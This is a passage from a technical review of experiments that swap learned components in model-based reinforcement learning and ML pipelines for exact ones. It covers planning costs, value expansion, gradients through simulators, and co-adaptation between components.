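| Two-Room | 50 | 65 | 58 | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| Two-Room | 75 | 24 | 19 | 94 | 100 | 11 |
| Cube | 25 | 44 | 56 | 59 | 76 | 5 |
| Cube | 50 | 44 | 52 | 53 | 71 | 10 |
| Cube | 100 | 31 | 38 | 50 | 74 | 17 |
| Push-T | 25 | 90 | 94 | 88 | 95 | 3 |
| Push-T | 50 | 43 | 58 | 61 | 84 | 8 |
| Push-T | 100 | 14 | 13 | 28 | 36 | 9 |

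For the farthest Two-Room goals, exact dynamics alone lose 5 points and the graph cost alone gains 70, yet the two together gain 76. The interaction is $100 - 19 - 94 + 24 = 11$. For the farthest Cube goals it is $74 - 38 - 50 + 31 = 17$. There, a researcher who swapped in the simulator under the old cost would find a gain of 7 points and might conclude that the dynamics model was nearly good enough. Under the graph cost, the same swap gains 24. (Section 9 turns these tables into Shapley values.)

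The interaction is positive in all nine settings, so exact dynamics always helped more, or hurt less, under the graph cost than under the old cost. On Cube, the old cost hid most of the benefit of better predictions, which is partial masking. On Two-Room, better predictions slightly hurt performance under the old cost.

With exact dynamics, the graph cost still beat the old one by 16 to 81 points in eight of the nine settings, so it helps not only by keeping the planner away from the model's wrong predictions (Section 3). You et al. also gave the old cost four times as many candidates, with learned dynamics and the farthest goals of each task, but this added at most 3.2 points. They concluded that the shape of the cost, not the search budget, limited the planner.

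### Why exact predictions hurt on Two-Room

With the old cost and goals 25 steps away, the planner with exact dynamics failed on 16 of the 100 pairs. The planner with the learned model had solved 11 of those 16. In all 11, the agent with exact dynamics stopped beside the doorway, 32 to 68 pixels from the goal, when it needed to be within 16 pixels.

You et al. traced the true cost along a straight line from each stopping point to the goal. The cost rose at first and fell below its starting value only very near the goal. A planner with exact predictions correctly calculates that a partial advance would raise the cost, so it stays where it is. They suggest that the learned model succeeded because its errors sometimes made advancing look like the lower-cost option. The cost maps are direct evidence of the trap but only indirect evidence that the errors helped. Comparing the learned model's predicted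 costs of advancing and staying at those 11 stopping points would test this explanation.

The fall from 92 to 84 is fairly weak evidence by itself. With the exact model, the planner failed on 11 pairs it had solved with the learned model and solved 3 it had failed on. A split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time by chance. But success also fell at the two longer distances and in Gao and colleagues' 600 episodes.

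### How a misleading cost can empty the pool

The two diagnoses sound like rivals, but a bad cost can produce exactly the empty pools that Gao and colleagues found.

Suppose the agent starts at 0, the goal is at 10, and each plan is represented by the position where it ends. Any plan ending between 9 and 11 succeeds. The cost has a false valley at 3, and only successful plans have a lower cost than plans ending in the valley. The dynamics are exact. CEM draws 300 end positions from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.5, keeps the 30 with the lowest cost, and fits a new distribution to them.

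On average, about one of the first 300 candidates succeeds. The cost ranks it first, but CEM averages it with the other 29 candidates it keeps, which lie near 3. The new mean is about 3.2 and the new standard deviation about 1.3, so the chance that the second round contains a success is about 0.2%.

The table gives the approximate number of successful candidates out of 300 in each round, for this planner and for three changes to it.

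| Change | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost falls steadily all the way to the goal | 1 | 7 | 87 |
| Initial standard deviation doubled to 7 | 12 | 33 | nearly all |
| Search starts around 8 | 58 | nearly all | nearly all |

Repairing the cost fixes the planner, and so does either change to the search. Using four times as many candidates would not fix it if CEM still kept the best tenth. About 5 of the 120 candidates kept would be successes, the same share as before, and the mean would again settle near 3. The larger budget that You and colleagues used is therefore good evidence that the number of candidates was not the problem, but it did not test where the search starts or how widely it spreads.

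The example also shows that Gao and colleagues' finding that the cost ranked goal-reaching candidates first is only weak evidence for the cost's accuracy. A plan that ends at the goal image has a cost near zero under any distance, even one that is useless everywhere else. Their test checked the cost where it was almost certain to be right, but CEM uses it to compare plans that all fall short of the goal.

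Gao and colleagues do not state which of the 30 rounds they recorded, so it is unclear when the good candidates were missing. In pools with at least one goal-reaching candidate, such candidates made up 93–95% of the pool, which suggests a late round, when CEM has narrowed its search to nearly identical sequences. A late pool with no goal-reaching candidates shows that the search ended in the wrong place, but earlier pools may still have contained working plans.

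Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that LeWM's search sometimes loses a working plan. They ran CEM once on each of 200 problems per task, with learned dynamics, and executed the average plan after every round. On Two-Room, the plan from some round solved 165 problems, but the final plan failed on 12 of those. On Cube, the plan from some round solved 152, and the final plan failed on 25 of those. An earlier plan had therefore solved about a quarter of the problems that the final plan failed on Two-Room, and about a third on Cube. Repeating the test with exact dynamics would isolate the effect of the cost, since prediction errors could also have caused these losses.

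Scoring a known solution does not settle the dispute either. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Search or Scoring?*, using the planner's own cost. If the solution has a lower cost than every candidate the planner tried, they call the failure a search failure, and otherwise a scoring failure. On Wall, a doorway task much like Two-Room, they classified 19 of 25 failures of a different model, DINO-WM, as search failures. But with exact dynamics, a solution that ends at the goal image has a cost of zero, so every failure would count as a search failure, however many false valleys the cost contained. Jia and colleagues caution that a larger search may not solve the problems they label search failures.

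### Repairing either the search or the cost

Two repairs by Gao and colleagues support the idea that both parts were involved. One starts CEM's search around the actions of the most similar demonstration and changes nothing else. The other adds a second cost term, learned from demonstrations, that rates how well a sequence of actions suits the start and goal. These success rates were all measured with learned dynamics.

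| Task | Original planner | New start | Extra cost term | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87.7 | 98.2 | 98.8 | 99.2 | −10.1 |
| Cube | 66.2 | 88.3 | 76.8 | 94.7 | −4.2 |

On Two-Room, either the new start or the new cost removes most of the failures by itself. Someone who tried only one of them would therefore blame the part it changed, either the search or the cost. This is the joint effect from Section 2, but some interaction is unavoidable here because adding the separate gains would give an impossible 109%. On Cube, the new start helped twice as much as the extra cost term.

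More rounds of search did not help the original planner. Gao and colleagues tried 15, 30 and 60 rounds on one batch of 50 episodes for each task, again with learned dynamics. Success rates were 94%, 90% and 90% on Two-Room, and 70%, 66% and 68% on Cube. Extra rounds do not help a search that has already settled in the wrong local minimum.

Changing how the search samples actions can greatly reduce failures, at least with other models. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested three models that, like LeWM, take actions as input in blocks of five. The usual planner draws the five actions independently, so they partly cancel and the agent's net movement varies little. Drawing one action per block and repeating it five times cut failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, with the same models, costs and number of candidates.

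They attribute the 74 avoided failures to the search. By their definition, the model is responsible only for failures that no planner could avoid with the same model, cost and budget. A wider search that jumps over a false valley in the cost therefore counts entirely as a repair of the search, even if a better cost would have removed the need to jump. The gain seemed to depend on the search's width. When they tested one model with the new sampling but reduced the initial spread to match the old planner's net movement, the advantage disappeared.

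The case against the cost is strongest for distant goals. On Two-Room, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* reports that the squared distance between encodings stops rising at about 80 units of true distance and falls beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal can lower the cost. For goals recorded 100 steps ahead, a cost trained to predict the number of steps between two images raised success from 26% to 98%, with the dynamics model and search unchanged. For goals 25 steps ahead, it raised success only from 94% to 98%. The evidence comes from one trained model and 50 episodes at each distance, but it agrees with You and colleagues' results.

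Distant goals also weaken the test that Gao and colleagues used. If the goal is too far to reach in 25 actions, the first pool will be empty even for a planner that goes on to succeed. The planner then has to choose a useful place to stop on the way, and that choice depends on how the cost ranks places short of the goal. With the same CEM settings and exact dynamics, the graph cost raised success on the farthest Two-Room goals from 19% to 100%, so the search could solve all of those tasks when it had a suitable cost.

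For Two-Room, the cost is the better explanation, especially for distant goals. The search still contributed to the failures on nearby goals, because a better starting point could avoid the false valleys. The cause is less clear for Cube, where exact dynamics and the graph cost together still failed on 24% to 29% of pairs, so something else was wrong. You and colleagues suspect that the problem is contact, because a gripper just beside the cube looks much like one holding it but can't lift it. A distance based on similar images may miss that difference. The large gain from Gao and colleagues' new starting point makes it plausible that the search is also at fault.

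Other models don't necessarily share the fault in LeWM's cost. Jia and colleagues ran their test on Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, again with DINO-WM. When they computed the cost from real outcomes, a randomly chosen success had a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. This fell to 54%, close to chance, when they used the model's predictions. Exact dynamics would probably help such a planner a lot.

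### How far the two studies can be compared

The studies drew their episodes differently. You and colleagues discarded pairs whose start already met the goal's criterion, and on Two-Room they kept only pairs in different rooms. They cite *INTACT* (Sun, Zhao and Zhang, 2026), which found that LeWM's original sampling leaves 38% of Cube pairs already solved. If the planner solves 47.6% of the remaining pairs, as in You and colleagues' larger test with goals 25 steps away, its overall success is about 67%. Gao and colleagues' baseline of 66.2% is close to that, which suggests that many of their episodes were also solved at the start. If so, their 10.6-point gain from exact dynamics was about 17 points on the remaining episodes.

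Push-T can't help reconcile the studies, because only You and colleagues have usable results for it. Restoring a saved state in that simulator does not restore all the contact information its physics engine stores. Gao and colleagues therefore excluded the task, while You and colleagues reset the simulator and replayed every earlier action before testing each candidate.

You et al. tested exact dynamics on one set of 100 pairs with one random planner seed, because simulating every candidate is slow. The largest effects are still clear. With exact dynamics, the graph cost's advantage on the farthest Two-Room goals was 81 points, with a 95% interval of 73 to 88. Under the graph cost, exact dynamics added 6 points on those goals (interval 2 to 11) and 24 points on the farthest Cube goals (interval 15 to 33). Each interaction also depends on the effect of exact dynamics under the old cost, for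 which they give no intervals. The interaction values of 11 and 17 are therefore rough estimates, and the difference between them could easily be chance.

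## When a learned model's inaccuracy was helping

Wrong predictions may have helped the Two-Room planner in Section 5 by luck, by hiding a region where its goal cost was misleadingly low. A learned model can also help because it is smoother than the real dynamics. Replacing the learned model with an exact one then removes something the agent was using, even if no other component receives an unfamiliar state.

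Suppose a robot presses a button that moves only if the force $a$ exceeds 0.5. The reward is 1 if the button moves and 0 if it doesn't. A neural network trained on examples might round off the jump and predict a movement of

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-0.5)/0.1}}$$

At $a = 0.3$ the network predicts 0.12, where the true value is 0. But its prediction rises with force, by about 1.05 per unit, so an agent that improves its actions by following the gradient will press harder and eventually succeed. The exact dynamics are flat at $a = 0.3$, so the same agent would get a gradient of zero and keep its action the same. A planner that samples forces at random would do better with the exact model, because some samples would exceed 0.5 and the model would score them correctly. The effect of the swap therefore depends on whether the agent uses the model's predictions or their slopes.

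### Value expansion with the true simulator

Palenicek and colleagues tested both uses. Their agents are based on SAC, the model-free method from Section 4, and use a rollout of $H$ steps to improve the value estimate. Like the planner's score in Section 1, the improved estimate $Q^H$ combines the rewards along the rollout with the learned value of its last state. When $H = 0$, the agent is ordinary SAC and uses its learned value function directly.

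The critic variant uses $Q^H$ to compute the targets that train the value function, so it needs only the rollout's outputs. The actor variant trains the policy to increase $Q^H$ by differentiating through every step of the rollout, so it depends on the model's derivatives as well as its predictions.

They trained each variant with the true simulator and with a learned ensemble, at horizons of 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30. They used five control tasks, from balancing a pendulum to making HalfCheetah run, with nine training runs per setting. Each agent learned with its own model from the start, so these are retrained swaps.

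Exact dynamics raised the critic variant's final performance by up to about 20% over both SAC and the learned model. Most of the benefit came within five steps. Exact dynamics didn't improve the actor variant's final performance, and that variant learned slightly faster with the learned model. At long horizons, it often failed to learn a good policy with either model.

The critic's gain is small enough to miss in individual learning curves. The first version of the study, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2023), reported no clear trend in favour of the simulator. The later version combined the results across tasks, which made the gain visible.

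The later version also added four MinAtar games, miniature versions of Atari games. The agent there was DQN, which learns only a value function and picks the action with the highest value. Exact rollouts of up to 10 steps didn't help it, and long ones sometimes hurt. These runs had no learned model for comparison, so they show the limits of longer rollouts but not how much model errors hurt.

### What could explain the critic's plateau

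With exact dynamics, prediction errors can't build up over a rollout, so they can't explain why the critic variant stops improving after about five steps. Palenicek and colleagues tested other explanations.

One possible cause of the plateau was that longer rollouts make the targets noisier. The policy is random, so each extra step adds variation, and the variance of the targets did grow by orders of magnitude with the horizon. But switching to DDPG, an agent whose policy isn't random, removes this noise under exact dynamics, and the plateau remained. It also remained when SAC averaged 30 rollouts for each critic target, so noise is unlikely to be the cause.

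The discount factor was another possible cause of the plateau. Changing it made no difference on the pendulum task, the only task where this was tested. The critic's own gradients also looked normal at every horizon, which is unsurprising because training treats the target as a fixed number and never differentiates through the rollout.

The targets are a more promising clue. At 25 points during ordinary SAC training, Palenicek and colleagues compared them with returns from 300-step simulator rollouts. The average target was nearly the same at every horizon, and they concluded that the value function was already close to the true return, which would leave a longer rollout little to correct.

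But the averages cover a batch of states, so overestimates in some states could cancel out underestimates in others. Longer rollouts matched the distribution of true returns more closely, but part of that improvement may come from reproducing the spread of the returns. Comparing the average target with the average return for each state would show how much error the value function had.

They don't explain the plateau, but conclude that something other than model accuracy is the bottleneck. Their comparison with Retrace, which computes multi-step targets from recorded experience without a model, fits that conclusion. Retrace performed about as well as the critic variant with a learned model, and ran up to 15 times faster at $H = 5$.

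### Exploding gradients through exact dynamics

The actor variant has a clearer problem. To find out how the first action affects the end of a rollout, it multiplies together the effects of all the steps in between:

$$\frac{\partial s_H}{\partial a_0} = \frac{\partial s_H}{\partial s_{H-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial s_2}{\partial s_1}\,\frac{\partial s_1}{\partial a_0}$$

This leaves out how later actions respond to earlier states. When a foot hits the ground, a tiny change in its position can greatly change what happens next. If each step magnifies a small change tenfold, three steps magnify it a thousandfold. A learned model that smooths out the contact and magnifies the change by only 1.5 times per step takes about 17 steps to do the same.

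On HalfCheetah, the actor's gradients exploded at horizons of 3 and above with the exact simulator, but only at 20 and above with the learned model. The same thing happened with DDPG, so the randomness of SAC's policy did not cause this. On Hopper, the gradients exploded with the learned model too, so using a learned model does not guarantee stable gradients. Palenicek and colleagues show only a correlation between the explosions and the poor scores at long horizons.

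The exact gradient is correct for an infinitesimal change in the action. But training makes finite changes, and the slope at one point may be of little use for predicting their effects.

In *PWM*, Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in which the least accurate model leads to the best result. A ball thrown at a wall sticks to it unless it clears the top, and the aim is to choose the throwing angle that sends the ball farthest. They followed the gradient from the same starting angle using the true function and two neural networks. One network used the common ReLU activation, and the other used SimNorm, which turns groups of numbers into proportions and produces a smoother function.

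| Function used for the gradient | Model error | Shortfall from the best throw |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 0 | 16.85 |
| ReLU network | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| SimNorm network | 1.13 | 3.47 |

This example shows the effect on one problem from one starting point, but not how common it is. The robot experiments are better evidence. On five simulated locomotion tasks, PWM, which trains a policy by differentiating through a learned model, reached higher rewards overall than SHAC, which differentiates through the simulator itself. PWM didn't do well on the largest task, a humanoid with 152 action dimensions. It also started with a model trained on existing recordings, and this extra data may account for some of its advantage.

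Two further experiments make smoothness a more convincing explanation. The first, on a four-legged running task called Ant, changed only the learned model's activation functions. The less smooth versions predicted better and learned faster for the first million steps, but ended with worse policies. The second made the simulated contacts in Hopper stiffer and therefore more realistic. SHAC's performance fell by 48%, while PWM and PPO, a model-free method, did about as well as before. PPO's result suggests that the task had not become harder. SHAC had exact dynamics both times, so its drop in performance probably came from the steeper gradients.

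Ma, Ni and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* that a learned model's structure also matters. Training a policy through ordinary learned models failed in a double-pendulum task, where small changes grow quickly. These models feed each predicted state back in to predict the next one, so the gradient passes through the whole chain. Ma and colleagues prove that this gradient can grow exponentially with the horizon even if the gradient of each prediction is bounded.

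The alternative is a transformer that receives only the starting state and the list of actions. It predicts any later state directly, without relying on its own earlier predictions. Training through this model worked on the double pendulum, and in the chaotic and non-differentiable test problems it could give better gradients than the simulator.

### When a blurred reward guides exploration

An inaccurate model can also help an agent that never differentiates through it. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) reports an example in PanFlute, a small artificial task. With nine pipes, each of the nine actions lights the bottom cell of a different pipe, and the light then moves up one cell per step. The pipes have different lengths, and the agent earns a reward only when the top cells of all nine are lit at once. This requires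 nine particular actions in the right order, which an agent acting at random would produce about once in 387 million tries.

The task also lights all the top cells by itself with probability 1/81 per step, so agents can discover that this state is valuable, but they still have to learn how to produce it.

Young and colleagues trained DQN agents on 10-step rollouts, one using a model with the exact dynamics and rewards and the others using learned models. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of exploration separately for each type of agent and ran each setting 30 times. On some of the harder versions of PanFlute, two kinds of learned model produced better final policies than the exact one. These were retrained swaps too, since every agent learned its values from its own model.

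To find out why, they examined models from the nine-pipe task after 10,000 steps. The true reward is zero unless all nine top cells are lit, but the learned models tended to predict some reward when most of them were. An agent could therefore learn to light a few, then a few more. One of the models also mispredicted the dynamics, often predicting that all nine would light up when only most of them would.

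In a second test, they froze one kind of model at different stages of training and used each frozen copy to train a new value function for up to a million steps. Models with an intermediate amount of training led to near-optimal behaviour soonest. The reward the models predicted for six lit cells fell with further training, which fits the idea that the blurring had been useful.

Training changes more than the reward predictions, so this test doesn't isolate their effect. A researcher could test exact dynamics with learned rewards, and learned dynamics with exact rewards. If the first combination kept the advantage, the blurred rewards would be enough to explain it.

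Blurring helps in PanFlute because lighting more top cells is progress towards the reward, but it can mislead an agent elsewhere. *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that smoothing the rewards from the start of training made agents significantly worse. The paper attributes this to the reward model still being very wrong at that stage, so that agents receive positive rewards for bad actions. Smoothing helped once the agents were doing reasonably well.

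Saleh's (2023) University of Alberta master's thesis, *Should Models Be Accurate?*, makes a broader case for inaccurate models. In a T-shaped maze where the reward switches ends every 600 episodes, several inaccurate hand-made models did better than an accurate one. But the "accurate" model was accurate only in the transitions it included, and it left out all transitions from the cells beside the two ends. One of the models that beat it had the same gap but averaged the possible next states, so averaging may have helped. The experiments excluded the agent with complete, exact knowledge, so the thesis doesn't establish that an inaccurate model can beat an exact one.

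### Three reasons for a small gain

If an oracle barely improves the score, the learned component may already have been accurate enough. Another part of the agent may be limiting performance. Or the swap may have removed a benefit along with the error, as it did when exact dynamics removed the uncertainty penalty in Section 4. Each possibility calls for a different measurement. (Section 8 gives a rule for interpreting swaps that have no effect.)

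A researcher can test whether the learned component was accurate enough by comparing what the learned and exact versions give the rest of the agent in the same states. The quantity to compare is the target for each state in the critic variant and the policy's gradient in the actor variant. Measuring prediction error alone isn't enough, because two models can make nearly identical predictions but have very different slopes.

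*Trust What Repeats* (Dang and Edelkamp, 2026) shows how large that difference can be. It studies *SuperMimic* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to copy human movements. SuperMimic learns a differentiable model of a simulator whose dynamics are already known, so the simulator doesn't need to provide gradients. The model's predicted returns were within 1% of the simulator's.

From each of 5,456 starting states, Dang and Edelkamp took the model's gradient for a 64-step rollout and shifted the actions slightly in both directions along it. They then measured what share of the predicted change in return appeared in the simulator and what share appeared in the model's own rollouts. The table gives the median share for gradients of different sizes.

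| Gradient size, as a multiple of the median | Change confirmed by the simulator | Change confirmed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 1 to 3 | 89% | 99% |
| 3 to 10 | 45% | 87% |
| 10 to 30 | 7% | 22% |
| Above 30 | 0% | 3% |

When a gradient is between 3 and 10 times the median size, the model is fairly smooth but wrong about how the simulator responds. Above 10 times, even the model's own rollouts don't change by the amount its gradient implies. These large gradients were rare but had a big influence on training. With the original method, the largest 0.5% of gradients made up 22% of the total.

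The average score rose from 0.948 to 0.960, where 1 is perfect, mainly because each rollout's gradient was limited to 10 times the median. Better predictions alone might not have fixed the problem.

If the learned and exact components give the agent clearly different information but swapping them hardly changes the score, another part of the agent may be limiting the score. Repairing that part and repeating the swap would test this. On the farthest Cube goals in Section 5, the gain from exact dynamics more than tripled with a better goal cost.

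To detect a lost benefit, a researcher has to replace one property of the component at a time. *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation* (Amigo, Khorrambakht et al., 2025) does this for dynamics models. Its agent gets the states in each rollout from the simulator and the gradients at those states from a learned model.

| Source of the states | Source of the slopes | Final performance |
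|---|---|---|
| Learned model | Learned model | Little more than half that of the mixed agent |
| Simulator | Learned model | Mixed agent |
| Simulator | Simulator | Similar to the mixed agent |

Using exact states nearly doubled the average score, and adding exact slopes then helped little. So the errors that mattered most on these tasks were in the predicted states. Amigo and colleagues also found that the mixed agent's gradients were closer in direction to the simulator's than gradients computed along predicted rollouts were. That is a good sign only where the simulator's gradients are useful, and they may not be with stiff contacts or long rollouts.

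The same mixed agent would be a good test of the actor variant in Palenicek and colleagues' experiments, where the swap made both the states and the slopes exact. If exact states with learned slopes beat both the fully learned and the fully exact versions on HalfCheetah, the swap would have failed to improve performance because the gain from exact states was cancelled by the loss from exact slopes. If the mixed agent did no better than the other two, the learned states were probably accurate enough, or something else was limiting performance.

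## Parts trained to compensate for each other's faults

A fault that is useless in itself can become useful if another component learns to correct for it, unlike the smooth dynamics and blurred rewards in Section 6, which were useful in their own right. Suppose a robot's camera reports only 80% of the true distance to an object. A controller trained with that camera learns to reach 1.25 times the reported distance. For an object 40 cm away, the camera reports 32 cm and the arm correctly reaches 40 cm. If someone repairs the camera, it reports 40 cm and the arm reaches 50 cm.

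In co-adaptation, training has fitted one component to the faults or habits of another, and the fit fails when the other component changes. The errors cancel, as they did by luck for plans P and Q in Section 2. Because training produced the cancellation here, it probably holds for most inputs the two components received in training.

The controller can fully correct only a consistent fault. Suppose instead that the camera is right on average but adds random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, while true distances vary around a known average with variance $\tau^2$. To minimise its squared error, the controller multiplies each reported deviation from the average by $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, because part of the deviation is probably noise. The mean squared errors are then:

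| Camera | Controller | Mean squared error | With $\tau^2=\sigma^2=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Trained on noisy readings | $\tau^2\sigma^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ | 0.5 |
| Exact | Trained on noisy readings | $\tau^2\sigma^4/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)^2$ | 0.25 |
| Exact | Trained on exact readings | 0 | 0 |

The frozen swap in the second row gives only half the possible gain because the controller is still too cautious. Co-adaptation can therefore make a swap harmful or just reduce its benefit.

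### Human repairs to a captioning system

The clearest experiments come from perception systems, which interpret images and take no actions. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) studied a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what the image contains. A language model, which never receives the image, turns these words into 500 candidate captions, and a reranker picks the one that best fits the image.

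Nobody had perfect versions of these components, so the researchers paid crowdworkers to correct each component's output for 1,000 images. The researchers then fed the corrections back into the system without retraining any component, and had workers rate the final captions.

| Repaired component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
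| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The three separate gains sum to 27.5 points, so the repairs look nearly additive. The remaining 1.6 points are about the size of the sampling error in any one of these percentages.

The average over all the images hides cases in which correcting one component made a caption worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". Correcting the word list made the caption worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues call this non-monotonic error, meaning that a better output from one component can lead to a worse output from the system.

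Correcting the detector's words for activities did not help even on average. Correcting only its words for objects gave 69.1% satisfactory captions, but correcting only its words for activities gave 57.1%, slightly below the unrepaired system. Correcting both gave 68.0%, slightly below correcting objects alone. Both drops are small enough to be chance. But the activity corrections also lowered the language rating from 4.51 to 4.43 out of 5. The paper attributes this to the language model, which could not always build a sensible sentence around a correct verb and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office".

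Non-monotonic error, in which repairing one part makes the system's output worse, does not prove co-adaptation. It can arise when designers tune a component to suppress an earlier component's mistakes, but the parts of this system were trained separately. The teddy bear caption more likely exposed a weakness the language model already had. Ratings of previously satisfactory captions also fell slightly after some repairs. Part of that fall would probably have occurred without any repair, because captions selected for high ratings tend to score lower when people rate them again.

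The designers had expected the detector to offer the largest gain, but repairing the reranker helped more. The comparison favours the reranker because workers repairing it chose the final caption themselves, and no later component could make it worse. The language model repair was much weaker because workers could only remove bad captions from the ten best. A model that wrote better captions might have gained far more than 1.5 points.

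### Worse results after retraining

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that retraining the later components on the improved output does not always solve the problem. It defines a self-defeating improvement as a change that makes one model better on its own test but makes a later model worse, even after the later model is retrained.

To explain how this can happen, they split the later model's error into three parts. Let $v$ be the earlier model and $w$ the later one, which receives $v$'s output. Let $L(w \circ v)$ be the average loss of the two together on the later model's task, and $L^*$ the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve from the original data. Then

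$$\begin{aligned}
L(w \circ v) - L^* ={}& \left[L(w^\dagger \circ v) - L^*\right] && \text{(upstream error)} \\
&+ \left[L(w^\dagger_{\mathcal H} \circ v) - L(w^\dagger \circ v)\right] && \text{(approximation error)} \\
&+ \left[L(w \circ v) - L(w^\dagger_{\mathcal H} \circ v)\right] && \text{(estimation error)}
\end{aligned}$$

where $w^\dagger$ is the best conceivable later model for $v$'s output and $w^\dagger_{\mathcal H}$ is the best one that the chosen type of model can represent.

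Upstream error comes from information missing from $v$'s output. An image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by giving all dogs the same description, which would make it useless for telling breeds apart. Approximation error rises if the improved output needs a more complicated later model than the chosen type allows, such as one with a curved boundary when the classifier can draw only straight ones. Estimation error rises if a suitable later model exists but takes more training data to find.

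Upstream error can also rise when two earlier models feed the same later one. In one of the paper's toy examples, the two earlier models make opposite mistakes, and the later model learns to combine their outputs into perfect predictions. Making one of the earlier models perfect removes the information its mistakes carried, so the later model gets worse, and retraining it cannot recover that information.

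Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians. A depth model compares images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates the disparity, which is how far each point shifts between them. Disparity is inversely proportional to distance, so a small disparity error causes a much larger distance error for a faraway car than for a nearby one. Wu and colleagues trained one version of the model to minimise distance errors and another to minimise disparity errors. The second counted as the improved model because its disparity error on the test images was lower, at 1.21 compared with 1.28. The table gives average precision for detectors trained with each version, and for exact depth.

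| Target | Detector | Original depth model | Improved depth model | Exact depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians | Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians | Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

For cars, the likely cause is upstream error. The improved depth model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were. The drops are only about one point, but they appear with both detectors.

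The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the depth estimates had improved. But the detectors had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and the noisier data on distant ones probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. After training on nearby pedestrians only, Point-RCNN scored 30.53 with the original depth model and 34.20 with the improved one. The improved depth model now raised the detector's score, but not above the original system's 34.42. Frustum PointNet also benefited, and its score rose to 46.14.

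Exact depth raised Point-RCNN's car score by 28 points, while the improved depth model lowered it by 1.2. If the gain were proportional to the reduction in depth error, the improved model would have added about 1.5 points. Exact depth removes errors at every distance, but the improved model's new training loss reduced them nearby and increased them far away. The gain from a perfect component therefore doesn't predict how much a somewhat better one will help, or whether it will help at all.

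### Better perception in robots and cars

Robot controllers built on vision-language models show a similar mismatch. These models answer questions about images, and developers often train them on skills that seem relevant to robots, such as pointing to a location or judging distances. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this extra training helps once the whole model has learned to control a simulated arm. One dataset improved a model's pointing by about 20%, and another improved performance on that dataset's own test by 60%. But every model with the extra training controlled the arm about as well as the same model without it, or slightly worse.

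Training the image encoder to predict robot actions helped more. When the encoder stayed frozen during control training, success rose from 27.6% to 45.7%. When the encoder could keep learning, success rose only from 56.3% to 59.4%, or about three trials out of 96. The first result suggests that features suited to answering questions lack some of what a controller needs, which would count as upstream error.

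Retraining often does work, however. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained three driving planners to produce image features resembling those of a large pretrained vision model. All three improved on a standard driving benchmark:

| Planner | Original score | Score with better features |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 83.6 | 89.0 |
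| DiffusionDrive | 84.5 | 91.9 |
| Rap* | 72.8 | 83.7 |

Training the encoder to imitate a vision model with random weights lowered the scores of both planners tested, so the extra training objective alone does not explain the gain from better features. Those features added twice as many points for one planner as for another, so the gain depends on the planner. The encoder in these systems also kept learning from the planner's own training objective. That may have protected them from the problem in Wu and colleagues' system, where the depth model was trained without regard to the detectors.

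### Co-adaptation in an agent

The error split and the basic logic of co-adaptation also apply to agents, but results from still images don't show how an agent's errors will develop. Repairing one part of an agent can change its actions and therefore what it observes next, whereas repairing a detector doesn't change the next photograph in a test set.

Feedback can remove the effects of mild co-adaptation, but it can amplify the effects of severe co-adaptation. Suppose the robot with the repaired camera looks and moves repeatedly. Its first movement overshoots the object by 10 cm. It then moves back 12.5 cm and ends up 2.5 cm from the object, and each further movement cuts the error to a quarter of its previous size. But if the original camera had reported only 40% of the distance, the controller would have learned to multiply by 2.5. After the repair, its first movement would overshoot by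 60 cm, its second would leave it 90 cm away on the other side, and the error would keep growing. For a camera that used to report a fraction $k$ of the distance, each movement multiplies the remaining error by $1 - 1/k$, so the arm settles only if $k$ is above one half.

*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest test in an agent. A planner generates a series of images showing how a robot's workspace should look at successive points in a task, and a controller moves the arm to match each image in turn. The researchers first trained both on recordings of human operators. They then let the pair attempt tasks, kept recordings of the successful attempts, and trained a new planner and a new controller on an equal number of these recordings.

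They then tested all four pairings on sequences of five tasks.

| Planner | Controller | Average tasks completed in a row | All five completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 2.69 | 29.0% |
| New | Original | 2.45 | 24.4% |
| Original | New | 2.86 | 33.4% |
| New | New | 2.89 | 34.7% |

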